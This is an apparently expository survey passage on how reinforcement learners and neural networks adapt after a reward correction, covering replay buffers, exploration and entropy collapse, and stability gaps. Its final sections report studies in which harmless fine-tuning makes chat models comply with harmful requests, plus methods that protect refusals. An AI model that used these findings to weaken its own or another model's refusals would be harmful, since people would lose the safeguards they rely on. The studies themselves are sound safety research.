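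### Why neither a large nor a small memory works

PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed because of how they store experience. Like many reinforcement learners, they train on random samples from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps. Consecutive steps are similar, so a neural network that trains only on the latest ones tends to lose what it learned from others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sampling from a large buffer prevents this. When the buffer is full, new steps replace the oldest ones.

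After the reward at T1 falls from 4 to 1, a large buffer still contains many records in which T1 earned 4. A model that minimizes squared error predicts the average of the rewards it trains on, which is 4 − 3f if a fraction f of the T1 records are new. From the same distance, T1 looks worse than T2 only once f exceeds two thirds. Until then, a planner using the model keeps going to T1, even though the learner has experienced the lower reward many times.

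A small buffer loses the old records of T1 sooner. But in phase 2 every new record comes from the zone, so the buffer also loses its records of T2 and of the space in between. The model then predicts the reward at T1 correctly but no longer predicts any reward at T2.

Wan and colleagues observed both failures in DreamerV2. When they kept its full buffer, it overestimated the reward at T1 in phase 2 and still did so at the end of phase 3, after training across the whole space. When they cleared the buffer at each change and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but was completely wrong about the rest of the space. In the follow-up study *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at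 T1 at the end of phase 2. The formula above gives this value for an even mix of old and new records.

A buffer of intermediate size doesn't solve the problem either. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tried a range of sizes on an 8-by-8 grid. With the two largest buffers, which held 900,000 and 1.8 million records, the learner came close to the best possible reward early in phase 2 and then got worse again. They attribute the temporary improvement to a period when new records of T1 outnumber the old ones and the buffer still holds records of the other squares. A tester who stopped then would have concluded that the correction had worked.

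They attribute the later decline to the buffer deleting the records of the other squares. Deletion can't fully explain it, because the larger buffer had room for every record and deleted nothing. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) describes a second problem that would account for the decline. As records from the zone accumulate, they make up a growing share of each random sample, so the model rarely trains on the other records even though they are still in the buffer.

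### Deleting only the records near new ones

As a remedy, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues propose deleting records by place as well as by age. For each new record, the program finds the stored records that started from a nearby situation. If there are already more than a set number, it deletes the oldest. New records from the zone then replace old records from the zone, and the records of T2 stay in the buffer. The learner doesn't need to detect the change.

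A learner that sees only images still needs a way to measure which situations are nearby. Comparing pixels wouldn't work, because two images can look almost the same even when many moves separate them. Instead, the learner moves at random for a while before the main training. A neural network then learns to turn each situation into a list of numbers, so that situations one action apart get similar lists and randomly chosen pairs get different ones. The distance between two lists measures how near the situations are, and the network stays fixed from then on.

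With this buffer, a simple planning learner came close to the best possible reward in phase 2 on Mountain Car and the small grid. With ordinary buffers of every size, the learner failed to stay near that level. The new buffer also needed far less memory. On Mountain Car, it held about 30,000 records at the end, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, and deleting single steps would leave gaps, so the program kept the sequences and blanked out only the old rewards. Both systems then adapted on the arm task, and DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. DreamerV2 also adapted when the targets moved to new positions in each episode.

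Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that random movement may not cover enough of a harder environment for learning a useful measure of nearness, and that the arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target. The method is also limited because it replaces old records only in places the learner visits. If the designers had raised the reward at T2 while the learner was staying near T1, the buffer would have kept the old reward for T2.

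Alver and colleagues adapted faster by also dividing the model. Their learner groups situations by reward and gives each group its own records and its own part of the network for predicting reward. A separate classifier detects rewards that don't fit the learner's past experience. The learner then clears the affected group's records and retrains only that group's reward predictor. This worked on Mountain Car, the grid and the arm, including versions with noisy rewards and a slippery zone. In every run, the learner found the same division into T1, T2 and everything else. This division is easy to find in the LoCA tasks because they have only three levels of reward. It is less clear how the method would divide a task where most situations give slightly different rewards.

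### Relabeling stored experience

All these methods assume that nobody tells the learner the new reward. Designers who can compute it can relabel the stored records instead. In the LoCA test, they would change each stored reward of 4 at T1 to 1. The large buffer would then be accurate across the whole space, so they would not have to choose between outdated records and forgotten ones.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used this approach for robots that learn from human preferences. Each new round of human comparisons changes the fitted reward function, so the robot's objective shifts repeatedly during training. Most earlier systems of this kind trained only on fresh experience, which copes with the shifts but needs a lot of data. To reuse old experience, *PEBBLE* recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward function changes. It outperformed earlier preference-based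 methods on simulated walking and object-handling tasks.

Relabeling requires records of everything the new reward depends on. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system without such records. Its agents received a small extra reward whose weights changed from episode to episode, and the buffer stored the resulting rewards without the quantities needed to recompute them. Each training sample therefore mixed rewards from up to 5,000 episodes with different weights. The paper attributes the training failure to the constant changes in the extra reward, even though it was only about a twentieth the size of the main one.

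Relabeling also requires the relevant records. It would not have helped with Composer's broken tool calls, because the training data left them out. Similarly, if a correction raises the reward for something the learner has never done, the buffer has no examples of it to relabel.

When relabeling isn't possible, designers can keep the old records and sample them less often. *GB-DQN* (2025) gives recent records exponentially more weight. Many learners sample the records with the largest forecast errors most often, because they usually learn the most from those. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) points out that once a learner has adapted to a change, the outdated records often have the largest errors, so this method brings them back into training. A version that accounts for the change did 11.5 percent better than the best existing sampling methods on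 four simulated movement tasks.

### How much of the delay comes from the buffer

Experiments from September 2026 give a rough idea of how much a buffer alone can slow a learner down. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) compared DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer, with Disco103, a learning rule found by computer search that had beaten hand-designed rules on standard benchmarks. Both played Catch, a game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball on an 8-by-8 grid. The reward switched after 87,000 steps, and the learners then had another 87,000 to recover.

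The switch reversed the controls in one version, which is a change in the world, and moved the reward in another, which is closer to a correction. Luo ran DQN with its usual buffer of 100,000 records, with a buffer of 28,672 records to match Disco103's, and with the usual buffer emptied at the switch. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play, and each result comes from 18 runs.

| Learner | Average score after controls reversed | Average score after reward relocated | Runs reaching 0.8 after reward relocated |
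|---|---|---|---|
| Disco103 | 0.563 | 0.523 | 18 |
| DQN, usual buffer | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0 |
| DQN, matched buffer | 0.656 | 0.453 | 11 |
| DQN, buffer emptied at the switch | 0.881 | 0.622 | 14 |

With the usual buffer, Disco103 seemed to adapt far better than DQN. After the controls reversed, it led by 0.516 in Luo's run-by-run calculation. With matched buffers, it trailed DQN by 0.090, and with the emptied buffer by 0.315. The usual buffer was large enough to hold every record from before the switch, and new records made up half of it only after about 50,000 more steps. For most of the recovery period, DQN was therefore training mainly on records from before the controls reversed.

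The results for the relocated reward are less dramatic. Disco103 led by 0.484 with the usual buffer and by 0.070 with matched buffers. DQN led only with the emptied buffer, by 0.090. Even then, DQN's final score was about 0.79, compared with about 0.93 in runs without a switch, whereas Disco103 played almost perfectly. DQN's incomplete recovery could be due to its network's weights, which emptying the buffer leaves unchanged, or to limited exploration, since it was by then choosing a random action on only 5 percent of steps.

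Luo's comparison shows that a result about "adaptation" can reverse when the experimenter changes the size of a buffer. It can't show which learning rule adapts better, because the two systems also differ in how often they update. Emptying the buffer at exactly the right moment also requires an announcement of the switch, which Disco103 didn't get.

A separate experiment reversed the sign of the reward, so the learner had to avoid the game's old goal. A2C, a standard method that keeps no replay buffer, averaged 0.90 after the switch, compared with 0.71 for Disco103. Both ended close to perfect play. When Luo instead mirrored what the learner saw, A2C averaged 0.24 and Disco103 averaged 0.63. Having no old records therefore helped A2C after the reward reversal but was not enough after the mirroring.

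### Outdated values and undetected changes

Old values can persist in the network after the old records are gone, especially for situations the learner no longer visits. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, let such values fade. At every update, their method picks situations at random and moves their values slightly toward a baseline b:

new Q = (1 − η) × old Q + η × b

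With η = 0.01 and a baseline of 0, a value that receives no other updates halves after 69 of these steps. Values in places the learner visits recover through ordinary learning, and the others approach the baseline. The method needs no signal that anything has changed.

Störck and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. For any single value, the bound is smallest with either complete forgetting or none, depending on whether the old value or the baseline is likely to be farther from the truth. The LoCA corridor contains both cases. Just outside the zone, the old value of 3.76 is far too high after the cut, and zero would be more accurate. Next to T2, the old value of 2 is still correct, so fading it only adds error. Since the learner can't distinguish the two cases, it uses a moderate rate of forgetting for both.

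Learners did better with the method than without it in all six test environments. In three of these, the reward itself switched, for example between two landing pads for a simulated spacecraft. But PPO, an algorithm that trains only on fresh experience, scored highest in three of the six, including one of the landing tasks, though it failed completely to learn a task with two boxes. The method also needs a way to generate plausible situations at random, which is easy for a robot's joint angles but much harder for camera images or the text a language model reads.

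A learner can limit forgetting to the times when it seems necessary if it can detect the change. The January 2026 study *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* tests a Q-learner called MORPHIN that does this with a table of values and no buffer. It adds up how far each episode's reward departs from the running average, and reports a change when the total crosses a threshold. It then raises exploration to the maximum. Its learning rate also depends on the size of each forecast error:

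α* = α + (α_max − α)/(1 + e^−(|error| − k))

The experiments use k = 5, so the learning rate is close to its base value α when the error is 0, halfway to the maximum when the error is 5, and nearly at the maximum when the error is 20. The learner therefore overwrites badly wrong values quickly, without the lasting noise of a high fixed rate.

In the main experiment, the goal moved between opposite corners of a 9 by 9 grid every 300 episodes. After the first move, MORPHIN needed about 136 episodes to settle, and an ordinary Q-learner needed about 256. After the next two moves, MORPHIN needed about 175 and 168, while the ordinary learner didn't settle before the goal moved again. Over the whole run, MORPHIN took 1.7 times fewer steps. Much of this advantage may come from the choice of baseline, since the ordinary learner's exploration only declined and had almost stopped by the later moves.

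MORPHIN also kept high values for the earlier goal. This counts as a success in the study because the goal would later return to that corner. After a correction, however, the old goal is supposed to stay abandoned. High values left in the table could then bring back the old behavior, for instance if the learner entered a part of the grid it had not visited since the change.

In a simulated traffic junction, the detector caught the change to heavier traffic but missed the change back to lighter traffic, because the new rewards fell within the range it had already recorded. This did little harm, since lighter traffic is easier to manage and performance improved anyway. The same detector could also miss a correction that changes which actions earn a reward but leaves the totals in their usual range, and that could do more harm.

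## Experiments on exploration after a reward switch

Limited exploration may be one reason Luo's DQN learner didn't fully recover from a relocated reward, even with an emptied buffer. Most well-trained learners explore little when a correction arrives, because training has concentrated their choices on the old behavior. Like the learner in the two-action example, they rarely try the actions that the correction has made worthwhile.

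Some designers reduce exploration on a fixed schedule. *Intrinsically Motivated Acquisition of Modular Slow Features for Humanoids* (2017) describes a learner that chose between input signals and preferred the easiest to learn. The experimenters swapped two signals at various points in the schedule, with ten runs for each point. The learner consistently found the new best choice if the exploration rate was still above a threshold, but otherwise settled on the old one.

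### How reward narrows a policy

A language model explores by sampling each token (a word or part of a word) from its own probabilities, so it explores less as those probabilities become more concentrated. The usual measure of this is *policy entropy*:

H = −Σ π(a) × ln π(a), summed over all available actions a

Here π(a) is the probability of action a. Two equally likely actions give an entropy of 0.69. If one of them has a probability of 99 percent, the entropy is 0.056. A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero.

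Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter model while training it on math problems. Its entropy was about 0.37 per token before training. With a standard training method, entropy fell to 0.12 when they updated the model once per batch of answers, and to 0.02 when they updated it four times per batch. A fall to a very low level is called *entropy collapse*.

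A feedback loop causes the collapse. The model samples its most likely tokens most often. When an answer scores better than average, the update makes its tokens more likely and the unsampled alternatives less likely, so the next batch contains more of those tokens. Jin and colleagues tested this explanation by training two copies of the model. Entropy was 0.015 in the copy trained without tokens from worse-than-average answers and 0.88 in the copy trained without tokens from better-than-average answers.

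A model can gain skill without its entropy collapsing. Another copy received an entropy bonus whenever its entropy fell below the starting level. It kept an entropy of 0.31 and averaged 45.4 percent on five math benchmarks, compared with 45.0 percent for the collapsed model.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding a likely action lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely one raises it. Penalties have the opposite effects, so a correction that penalizes an old habit should make the model explore more.

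But the penalty works only if the training data include answers that earn different rewards. Many methods for training language models sample several answers to the same prompt and score each one relative to the others, so the model learns nothing when all the answers earn the same reward. Suppose a model shows the old behavior in 999 of 1,000 answers, and training samples 16 answers per prompt. In 98 percent of these groups, every answer shows the old behavior and receives the same penalty. The correction has no effect in those groups unless the answers differ in some other way that affects the reward. If the model showed the old behavior in only nine answers out of ten, every answer would show it in 19 percent of groups. With such methods, a learner may be slow to respond even to the removal of a reward, which is usually the easier case.

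### From a narrow policy to a slow correction

Jin and colleagues didn't change the reward after the collapse, so we can only infer that a collapsed language model would be slow to correct. Petrenko and colleagues provide some support for this inference. They report that models trained with their entropy-preserving methods remain trainable in new environments, but a new environment doesn't necessarily require a model to give up behavior it was rewarded for. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) adds that low entropy limits the size of the policy's updates when nothing controls entropy.

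In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) tested the inference directly on a very small learner. It played matching pennies, winning 1 if its coin matched the opponent's and losing 1 if it didn't. The opponent played heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. After each round, the learner saw what each choice would have earned, so it didn't need to explore.

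It was still slow to switch. The learner used softmax policy gradient, a common method that gives each action a score y and turns higher scores into higher probabilities. Each round changes the scores by

change in y(a) = η × π(a) × [u(a) − ū]

where η is the step size, u(a) is what action a would have earned, and ū is the average over the current policy. When the opponent switches to tails, the bracket for tails is large but its probability is tiny. Heads has a high probability but a tiny bracket, because a policy that nearly always plays heads earns almost exactly what heads earns. Both scores therefore barely move.

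Hedge, a method that leaves out the factor π(a), changes the odds in the same way as the policy in Fei and colleagues' study. That policy needed about 70 updates to go from choosing the old action 999 times in 1,000 to even odds. With the same step size and difference in reward, softmax policy gradient would need about 5,000 updates.

Hennes and colleagues measured the static regret of softmax policy gradient and Hedge. The regret of softmax policy gradient grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, but in direct proportion to the number of rounds once they added a third action that always lost. Hedge's regret stayed constant.

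Static regret hides how slowly Hedge adapts when rewards change. Hedge adds up all past rewards, so after 40 rounds of heads it needs about 40 rounds of tails before the totals are even, and it loses most of those rounds. Over all 100 rounds it still earns about as much as a player who always chose tails, and static regret measures only that comparison. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) shows the weakness in rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that changed every 3,000 steps. Hedge slowed down considerably after each change, while another rule, BNN dynamics, adjusted quickly.

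### When the reward moves to the opposite corner

When a task takes many steps, a learner may have to act against its old preferences several times in a row before it finds the new reward. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, moved a reward between opposite corners of a 10 by 10 grid every 10,000 episodes. After the first move, all their agents took a long time to find the reward because they had learned to head for the old corner, away from the new one.

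After later moves of the reward, an ordinary Q-learner still adapted slowly, but agents with a slowly changing memory adapted much faster. These agents stored each value as a chain of three linked numbers, which Kaplanis and colleagues compare to beakers connected by narrow tubes. The first number controls behavior and changes quickly. The other two slowly move toward it, and they pull it back toward older values when it changes. The agents could therefore recover what they had learned the last time the reward was in the same corner.

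This advantage rests on three runs per agent and is of little use for a one-time correction, which only the first move resembles. The slow memory could even do harm, since it pulls the agent's values back toward the goal the designers removed. Such a relapse would not have shown up as a fault in the experiment, because the old goal always became correct again.

Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022), in *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, moved a reward once, after 10,000 episodes, in three small mazes with squares of lava that ended the episode. Their main agent kept a forecast of which squares it would visit after each action and a separate record of the reward on each square. It combined the two to calculate the value of an action, so when the reward moved, it could change the reward record and reuse much of the forecast. It also learned to commit to an action for up to seven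 steps at a time.

An agent is far more likely to make a long detour if it commits to a direction for several steps at once. The agents chose at random 5 percent of the time. An agent that chooses its direction separately at every step has about a one in 20 trillion chance of walking seven steps in one particular direction against its preferences. The chance rises to at least one in about 11,000 if the agent picks a direction and a number of steps together.

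In the hardest maze, the main agent relearned the best route about 3.5 times faster than the next fastest agent, averaged over 50 runs. Agents that didn't learn how long to repeat an action failed, on average, to find the best route within 10,000 episodes. Repeating actions for random lengths of time, as one of these agents did, wasn't enough. The model-free agents kept returning to the old reward site for many episodes, even when they had learned to repeat actions.

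Users of a deployed system would see both the return visits and the detours. Sargent and colleagues measured returns and route lengths with exploration switched off, so their results don't show how often the agents walked into lava while they searched.

### Bonuses for surprise

A learner can also direct its exploration toward whatever has changed. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, trained a learner to predict its next observation and reward, and gave it a bonus when a prediction failed. After a change, the predictions get worse and the bonus rises, without anyone having to tell the learner about the change. The bonus fades as the learner gets used to the new situation.

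The learner moved through an endless grid where green items added 1 point and red items subtracted 1. The experimenters swapped these values every 1,000,000 or every 100,000 steps, either abruptly or gradually. The bonus improved average reward after abrupt reversals at both intervals. It made little difference after gradual reversals, because PPO, the underlying algorithm, was already close to the best possible score.

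Steinparz and colleagues report p-values below one in ten million for the abrupt reversals, but these overstate the certainty because they come from comparing many points along the learning curves of only five runs. Points from the same run aren't independent.

An undirected entropy bonus did not improve recovery after the reward was reversed. Steinparz and colleagues explain that the learner already knew how to collect both kinds of item and only had to change which ones it collected, so acting more randomly did not help. When they changed the colors of the items and background, the learner had to relearn more of the task, and the entropy bonus did help.

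They also found that PPO, itself a policy-gradient method, handled reversals better than the results of Hennes and colleagues suggest, and they suspect this is because PPO limits how much the policy can change at each update. But the same limit can slow recovery. With the usual setting, an action's probability can grow by a factor of about 1.2 per round of training, so rising from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 35 rounds.

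The part of the bonus for unexpected rewards is half the squared prediction error, so it ignores whether a reward was better or worse than expected. Right after a reversal, an item that has become harmful therefore gets the same bonus as one that has become valuable. The main concern for users is that, depending on how the designers weight the bonus, it could briefly reward the learner for repeating what the correction forbids. The study measured only average reward, which doesn't show whether this happened.

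### Networks that lose their ability to learn

A learner may try the right behavior and still be slow to learn from it. After long training, neural networks often become less able to learn new things, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. One symptom is a growing share of dormant neurons, which output zero for every input and so contribute little to further learning.

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested gradually increasing rewards as a remedy in *Reward Inflation* (October 2026). They multiplied each new reward by a factor that grew by 2 percent every 100,000 steps, and left the rewards already in the replay buffer unchanged. As a result, recent experience counts for more than old experience, and updates to the network stay larger as training goes on.

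In one experiment, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah trained for a million steps to run forward, and then the reward switched to running backward. The runner recovered faster with inflation over the next 200,000 steps, but later in training it performed about the same with or without it. Across eight runs per condition, total performance after the switch was higher with inflation (p = 0.044), which is modest evidence from a single task.

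Lee and colleagues say the test doesn't establish that having fewer dormant neurons caused the faster recovery, and other results in the study also give reasons for doubt. In ordinary training on the same runner, 2 percent inflation reduced the final share of dormant neurons only from 40.1 to 38.1 percent. Methods that reset or recycle parts of the network reduced it to between 12 and 18 percent but didn't consistently improve performance across tasks. The extra weight on recent experience could also explain the faster recovery, since the buffer held a million steps of running forward at the switch. But the inflation factor had reached only 1.22 by then, so this effect was modest too.

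Weighting recent rewards more heavily can also make a learner settle too early. In a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away, 19 percent of learners without inflation came to prefer the small reward. With inflation of 50 percent per 100,000 steps, far more than the runner had, 94 percent did. Reducing exploration more slowly lowered these figures to 0 and 59 percent. After a correction, a learner could similarly settle on the first acceptable replacement for its old behavior.

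The runner experiment measured only reward. It doesn't show whether the faster recovery involved more falls or more violent movements, which would matter for a real robot.

### Restarting exploration

Designers who know when a correction happens can turn exploration back up. Steinparz and colleagues did this with DQN, which otherwise failed to recover from reversed rewards. At each reversal, they restarted its exploration schedule, which steadily lowers the share of random actions from 100 to 5 percent. Together with a smaller buffer, this let DQN recover from abrupt reversals a million steps apart. But about half of all actions during this decline are random, so users of a deployed system would see its behavior get much worse before it improved. They again report only reward. Such a restart would need separate limits on unsafe actions.

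Restarting a language model's exploration is harder because the narrow choices are in its weights. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter AI research agent that answered questions by searching the web and examining images, using tools up to 75 times per question. During training, the agent's entropy fell sharply, its reward stopped rising, and it increasingly repeated a narrow set of research strategies. Tai, Zhang and colleagues went back to a version of the model from before this collapse.

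The training program checks for a large drop in entropy while the agent's answer scores plateau. If both persist over several checks, it restores an earlier checkpoint, including the optimizer's record of recent updates. It then resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate reduced from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Tai and colleagues don't apply the stronger bonus from the start because it could interfere with learning when the agent is already exploring widely.

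After they rolled back to step 20, entropy eventually recovered and the agent improved again. At step 25 it scored 42.3 percent on a test of visual web research, higher than the original run. The size of the gain is uncertain because this test allowed 75 rounds of tool use, and the same checkpoint scored 35.7 percent with a limit of 50. The report also doesn't separate the effects of the rollback, the entropy bonus and the lower learning rate.

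The objective stayed the same throughout, so using this method after a correction would be an extrapolation. The automatic trigger might not respond to a correction. If the correction penalizes a common behavior, the agent's scores fall rather than plateau. If it rewards something the agent never tries, the scores stay flat, but entropy may already be too low to fall further.

Designers could roll the model back to an earlier checkpoint themselves, but that checkpoint also learned from the old reward, so it may already have the unwanted habit, though perhaps less firmly. Rolling back also discards everything useful the model has learned since then. If developers did this between releases, users would encounter only the version that came out of the agent's renewed search. Tai and colleagues tracked tool use and answer length as well as scores, but didn't test whether the wider search brought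 back unwanted behavior.

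## Experiments on forgetting: damage to behavior the correction should leave alone

When a correction damages unrelated skills, some of the loss may be temporary, as in the stability gap De Lange and colleagues found in image classifiers. The collapse to 0.5 percent described earlier was extreme, but a temporary drop also appeared on easier material.

The table shows three of their benchmarks, in which the models rehearsed stored examples of earlier tasks while learning new ones. All figures are averages over the tasks.

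| Material | Lowest accuracy, tested after every update | Lowest accuracy, tested every 100 updates | Largest fall within 10 updates | Largest fall within 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.0% | 91.3% | 18.4 points | 21.2 points |
| Small photographs | 0.0% | 2.0% | 71.1 points | 76.0 points |
| Pictures in four styles | 9.6% | 15.8% | 15.1 points | 17.8 points |

Most of the damage happened within ten updates. On the digits, the drop in accuracy was also short. Each task lasted about 500 updates, and testing every 100 updates found the same lowest accuracy as testing every 1,000, so accuracy must have recovered within about 100 updates of a switch. On the photographs, testing every 100 updates completely missed one task's fall to zero in two of the five runs.

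The drop is deeper when the new task differs more from the old one. De Lange and colleagues trained a model on digits at three successive angles. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final accuracy fell by only 6.6 points, but the average low point fell from 94.3 to 69.2 percent. A correction that requires very different behavior may therefore do much more temporary damage than final accuracy indicates.

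### Why the protection starts late

De Lange and colleagues found the gap when training with five methods meant to prevent forgetting. Experience replay mixes stored examples into the training data. GEM alters any update that would increase the error on stored examples. LwF keeps the model's outputs close to those of a copy saved before the switch. EWC and SI penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

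Most of these methods combine two gradients, which are the directions in which to move the weights:

update direction = α × gradient for the new task + (1 − α) × gradient protecting the old tasks

Just after the switch, the gradient for the new task is large because the model does badly on that task. The protective gradient is close to zero because the model still fits its stored examples, its outputs match those of the saved copy, and its weights haven't moved. The protection takes effect only once the old skills have begun to suffer. De Lange and colleagues conclude that these methods preserve old skills at least partly by relearning them. This explanation fits GEM less well, because its protective gradient was often large at the switch, yet its gap was bigger than that of experience replay.

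A model with two weights, x and y, shows how the drop and the recovery can both come from ordinary training. Suppose an old skill is perfect when x = 0, and a new task requires x + y = 1. Both weights start at 0, and each update makes these changes:

change in x = 0.1 × [(1 − x − y) − x]

change in y = 0.1 × (1 − x − y)

The model could solve both tasks perfectly by changing y alone, to reach x = 0, y = 1. But training on the new task initially changes both weights equally, because the protective term, −x, is zero at the start. So x rises to 0.29 over eight updates, which damages the old skill, and then takes about 50 more updates to fall back below 0.05.

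### Keeping all the old data

In this example, the model has complete information about the old skill throughout training. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* tests the same situation by training real networks on all the old data together with the new data. On digits rotated by 80 degrees, the average lowest accuracy was still 86.7 percent, compared with a final accuracy of 97.5 percent. On photographs from 100 categories, learned in ten tasks, the figures were 22.5 and 32.2 percent.

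Complete data helped. With only a limited store of examples, accuracy in the same photograph experiment fell to 12.4 percent and ended at 22.8 percent. But because accuracy drops even with all the data, designers can't eliminate the drop just by storing more examples or choosing better ones. They also have to change how the model gets from the old solution to the new one.

That has proved difficult. The study added GEM's limits on updates to training that also rehearsed old examples. This raised the low point slightly on the rotated digits, from 83.1 to 84.1 percent, but lowered it from 33.2 to 7.2 percent on one photograph benchmark. Photograph experiments where the model saw each new example only once showed no clear gap, which may be partly because they used a learning rate ten times lower.

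Newer methods change the updates just after a switch. *STABLE* (2026) describes an optimizer that automatically pulls the weights back more strongly at that point, and reports substantially better retention. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) combines temporarily larger updates with a rescaling of the weights. This combination reduced the stability gap even when the model trained on all the data.

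Reinforcement learners have the same problem. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained four standard algorithms to balance a pole. Each new task scrambled the numbers describing the pole's position and movement, but the physics and the rewards stayed the same. Although the learners kept practicing all earlier tasks in equal proportion, every algorithm's performance on those tasks fell sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or fully.

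Pusch and colleagues also built models whose weights lay on a straight line between the versions saved before and after each new task. For two of the four algorithms, these intermediate models performed the first task about as well as the saved versions, even though performance had dropped sharply during training. A safer route therefore existed, as in the two-weight example. For the other two algorithms, performance also fell along the straight line. The rewards never changed, so the experiment shows what can happen to skills that should survive a correction, but not how a changed reward would affect the gap.

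### Lost skills and lost access to them

A drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the underlying knowledge. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer turns those features into an answer. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) replaced only the final layer when testing. Their replacement averages the features of each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the picture's features.

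On 100 kinds of photograph learned in five tasks, the ordinary final layer lost 54.0 percent of its earlier accuracy at the worst point. The substitute, using the same features and averages computed from all past training data, lost 13.9 percent. With averages computed from only 2,000 stored examples, it lost 23.9 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from the final layer. Łapacz and colleagues tested once per pass through the data, so they could have missed drops as brief as those on the digits.

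Training can also cause forgetting when the task doesn't change. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, divided a set of photographs into ten random portions, each with the same mix of classes, and trained a model on one portion at a time. The model reached 63.4 percent accuracy, compared with 73.7 percent when it trained on all the photographs together. When each portion contained different classes, accuracy was 53.0 percent, so about half of the total drop in accuracy came from dividing up the data. Lee and Storkey also found a stability gap when the portions had the same mix of classes.

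When developers retrain a system in cycles and an unrelated skill gets worse after a correction, the cause may be the new round of data, whatever its objective. To separate the effect of the correction from that of the new data, developers would need to retrain a second copy on equally fresh data without the correction and compare the two copies.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

In language models, the clearest example of such damage is the loss of refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning on harmless material can make the models comply with them. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers, with all safety-related questions removed. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose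 substantially for both models and with both fine-tuning datasets.

As a control, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but had one of the models write the answers, then trained it on those answers. It lost far less safety than it did with the human-written answers. With one set of questions, it became slightly safer after the first pass through the data, although it ended up a little less safe than it started. The fine-tuning procedure alone therefore can't explain the damage. Fraser and colleagues attribute it to the new content or format of the human-written answers. But a model's own answers are already likely under its current weights, so training on them probably changes the weights less. The control can't separate the effect of new content or format from the effect of larger updates.

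The random seed also affects compliance. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the same data with the same settings, compliance ranged from 73 to 82 percent across seeds. A developer who tests one run before a correction and one after it could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the correction.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 versions of eight chat models by fine-tuning them on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the data. Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven main models, while math word problems did so in only one of the models. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7 percent of harmful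 requests. Its versions with weakened refusals complied with 34 to 59 percent when training adjusted a small set of added weights, and with up to 84 percent when training adjusted all the weights.

Cao and colleagues then checked whether the models could still recognize harmful requests. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe separated the two kinds as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, and 87 percent in the others.

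This resembles what Łapacz and colleagues found in image classifiers, where the information survives but the model no longer acts on it in the same way. The cause is disputed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists earlier explanations, including a few unusual training examples, overly aggressive training settings and the shape of the error surface, and argues instead that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that turns recognition into refusal. The probe results fit that account but don't prove it, because a probe shows what information a model carries, not whether the model uses it.

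### Protecting refusals with old examples

If the loss of refusals is a form of forgetting, methods from continual learning should limit it. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested six of these methods in *Unforgotten Safety*. They first used 10,000 examples, half of them harmless requests that looked suspicious, to teach LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the model on math problems, movie reviews or programming.

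After plain fine-tuning on math, the model complied with 66.0 percent of harmful requests. The best all-round method, DER, reduced this to 0.5 percent. DER stores some safety prompts together with the raw scores that the original model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for changing those scores:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

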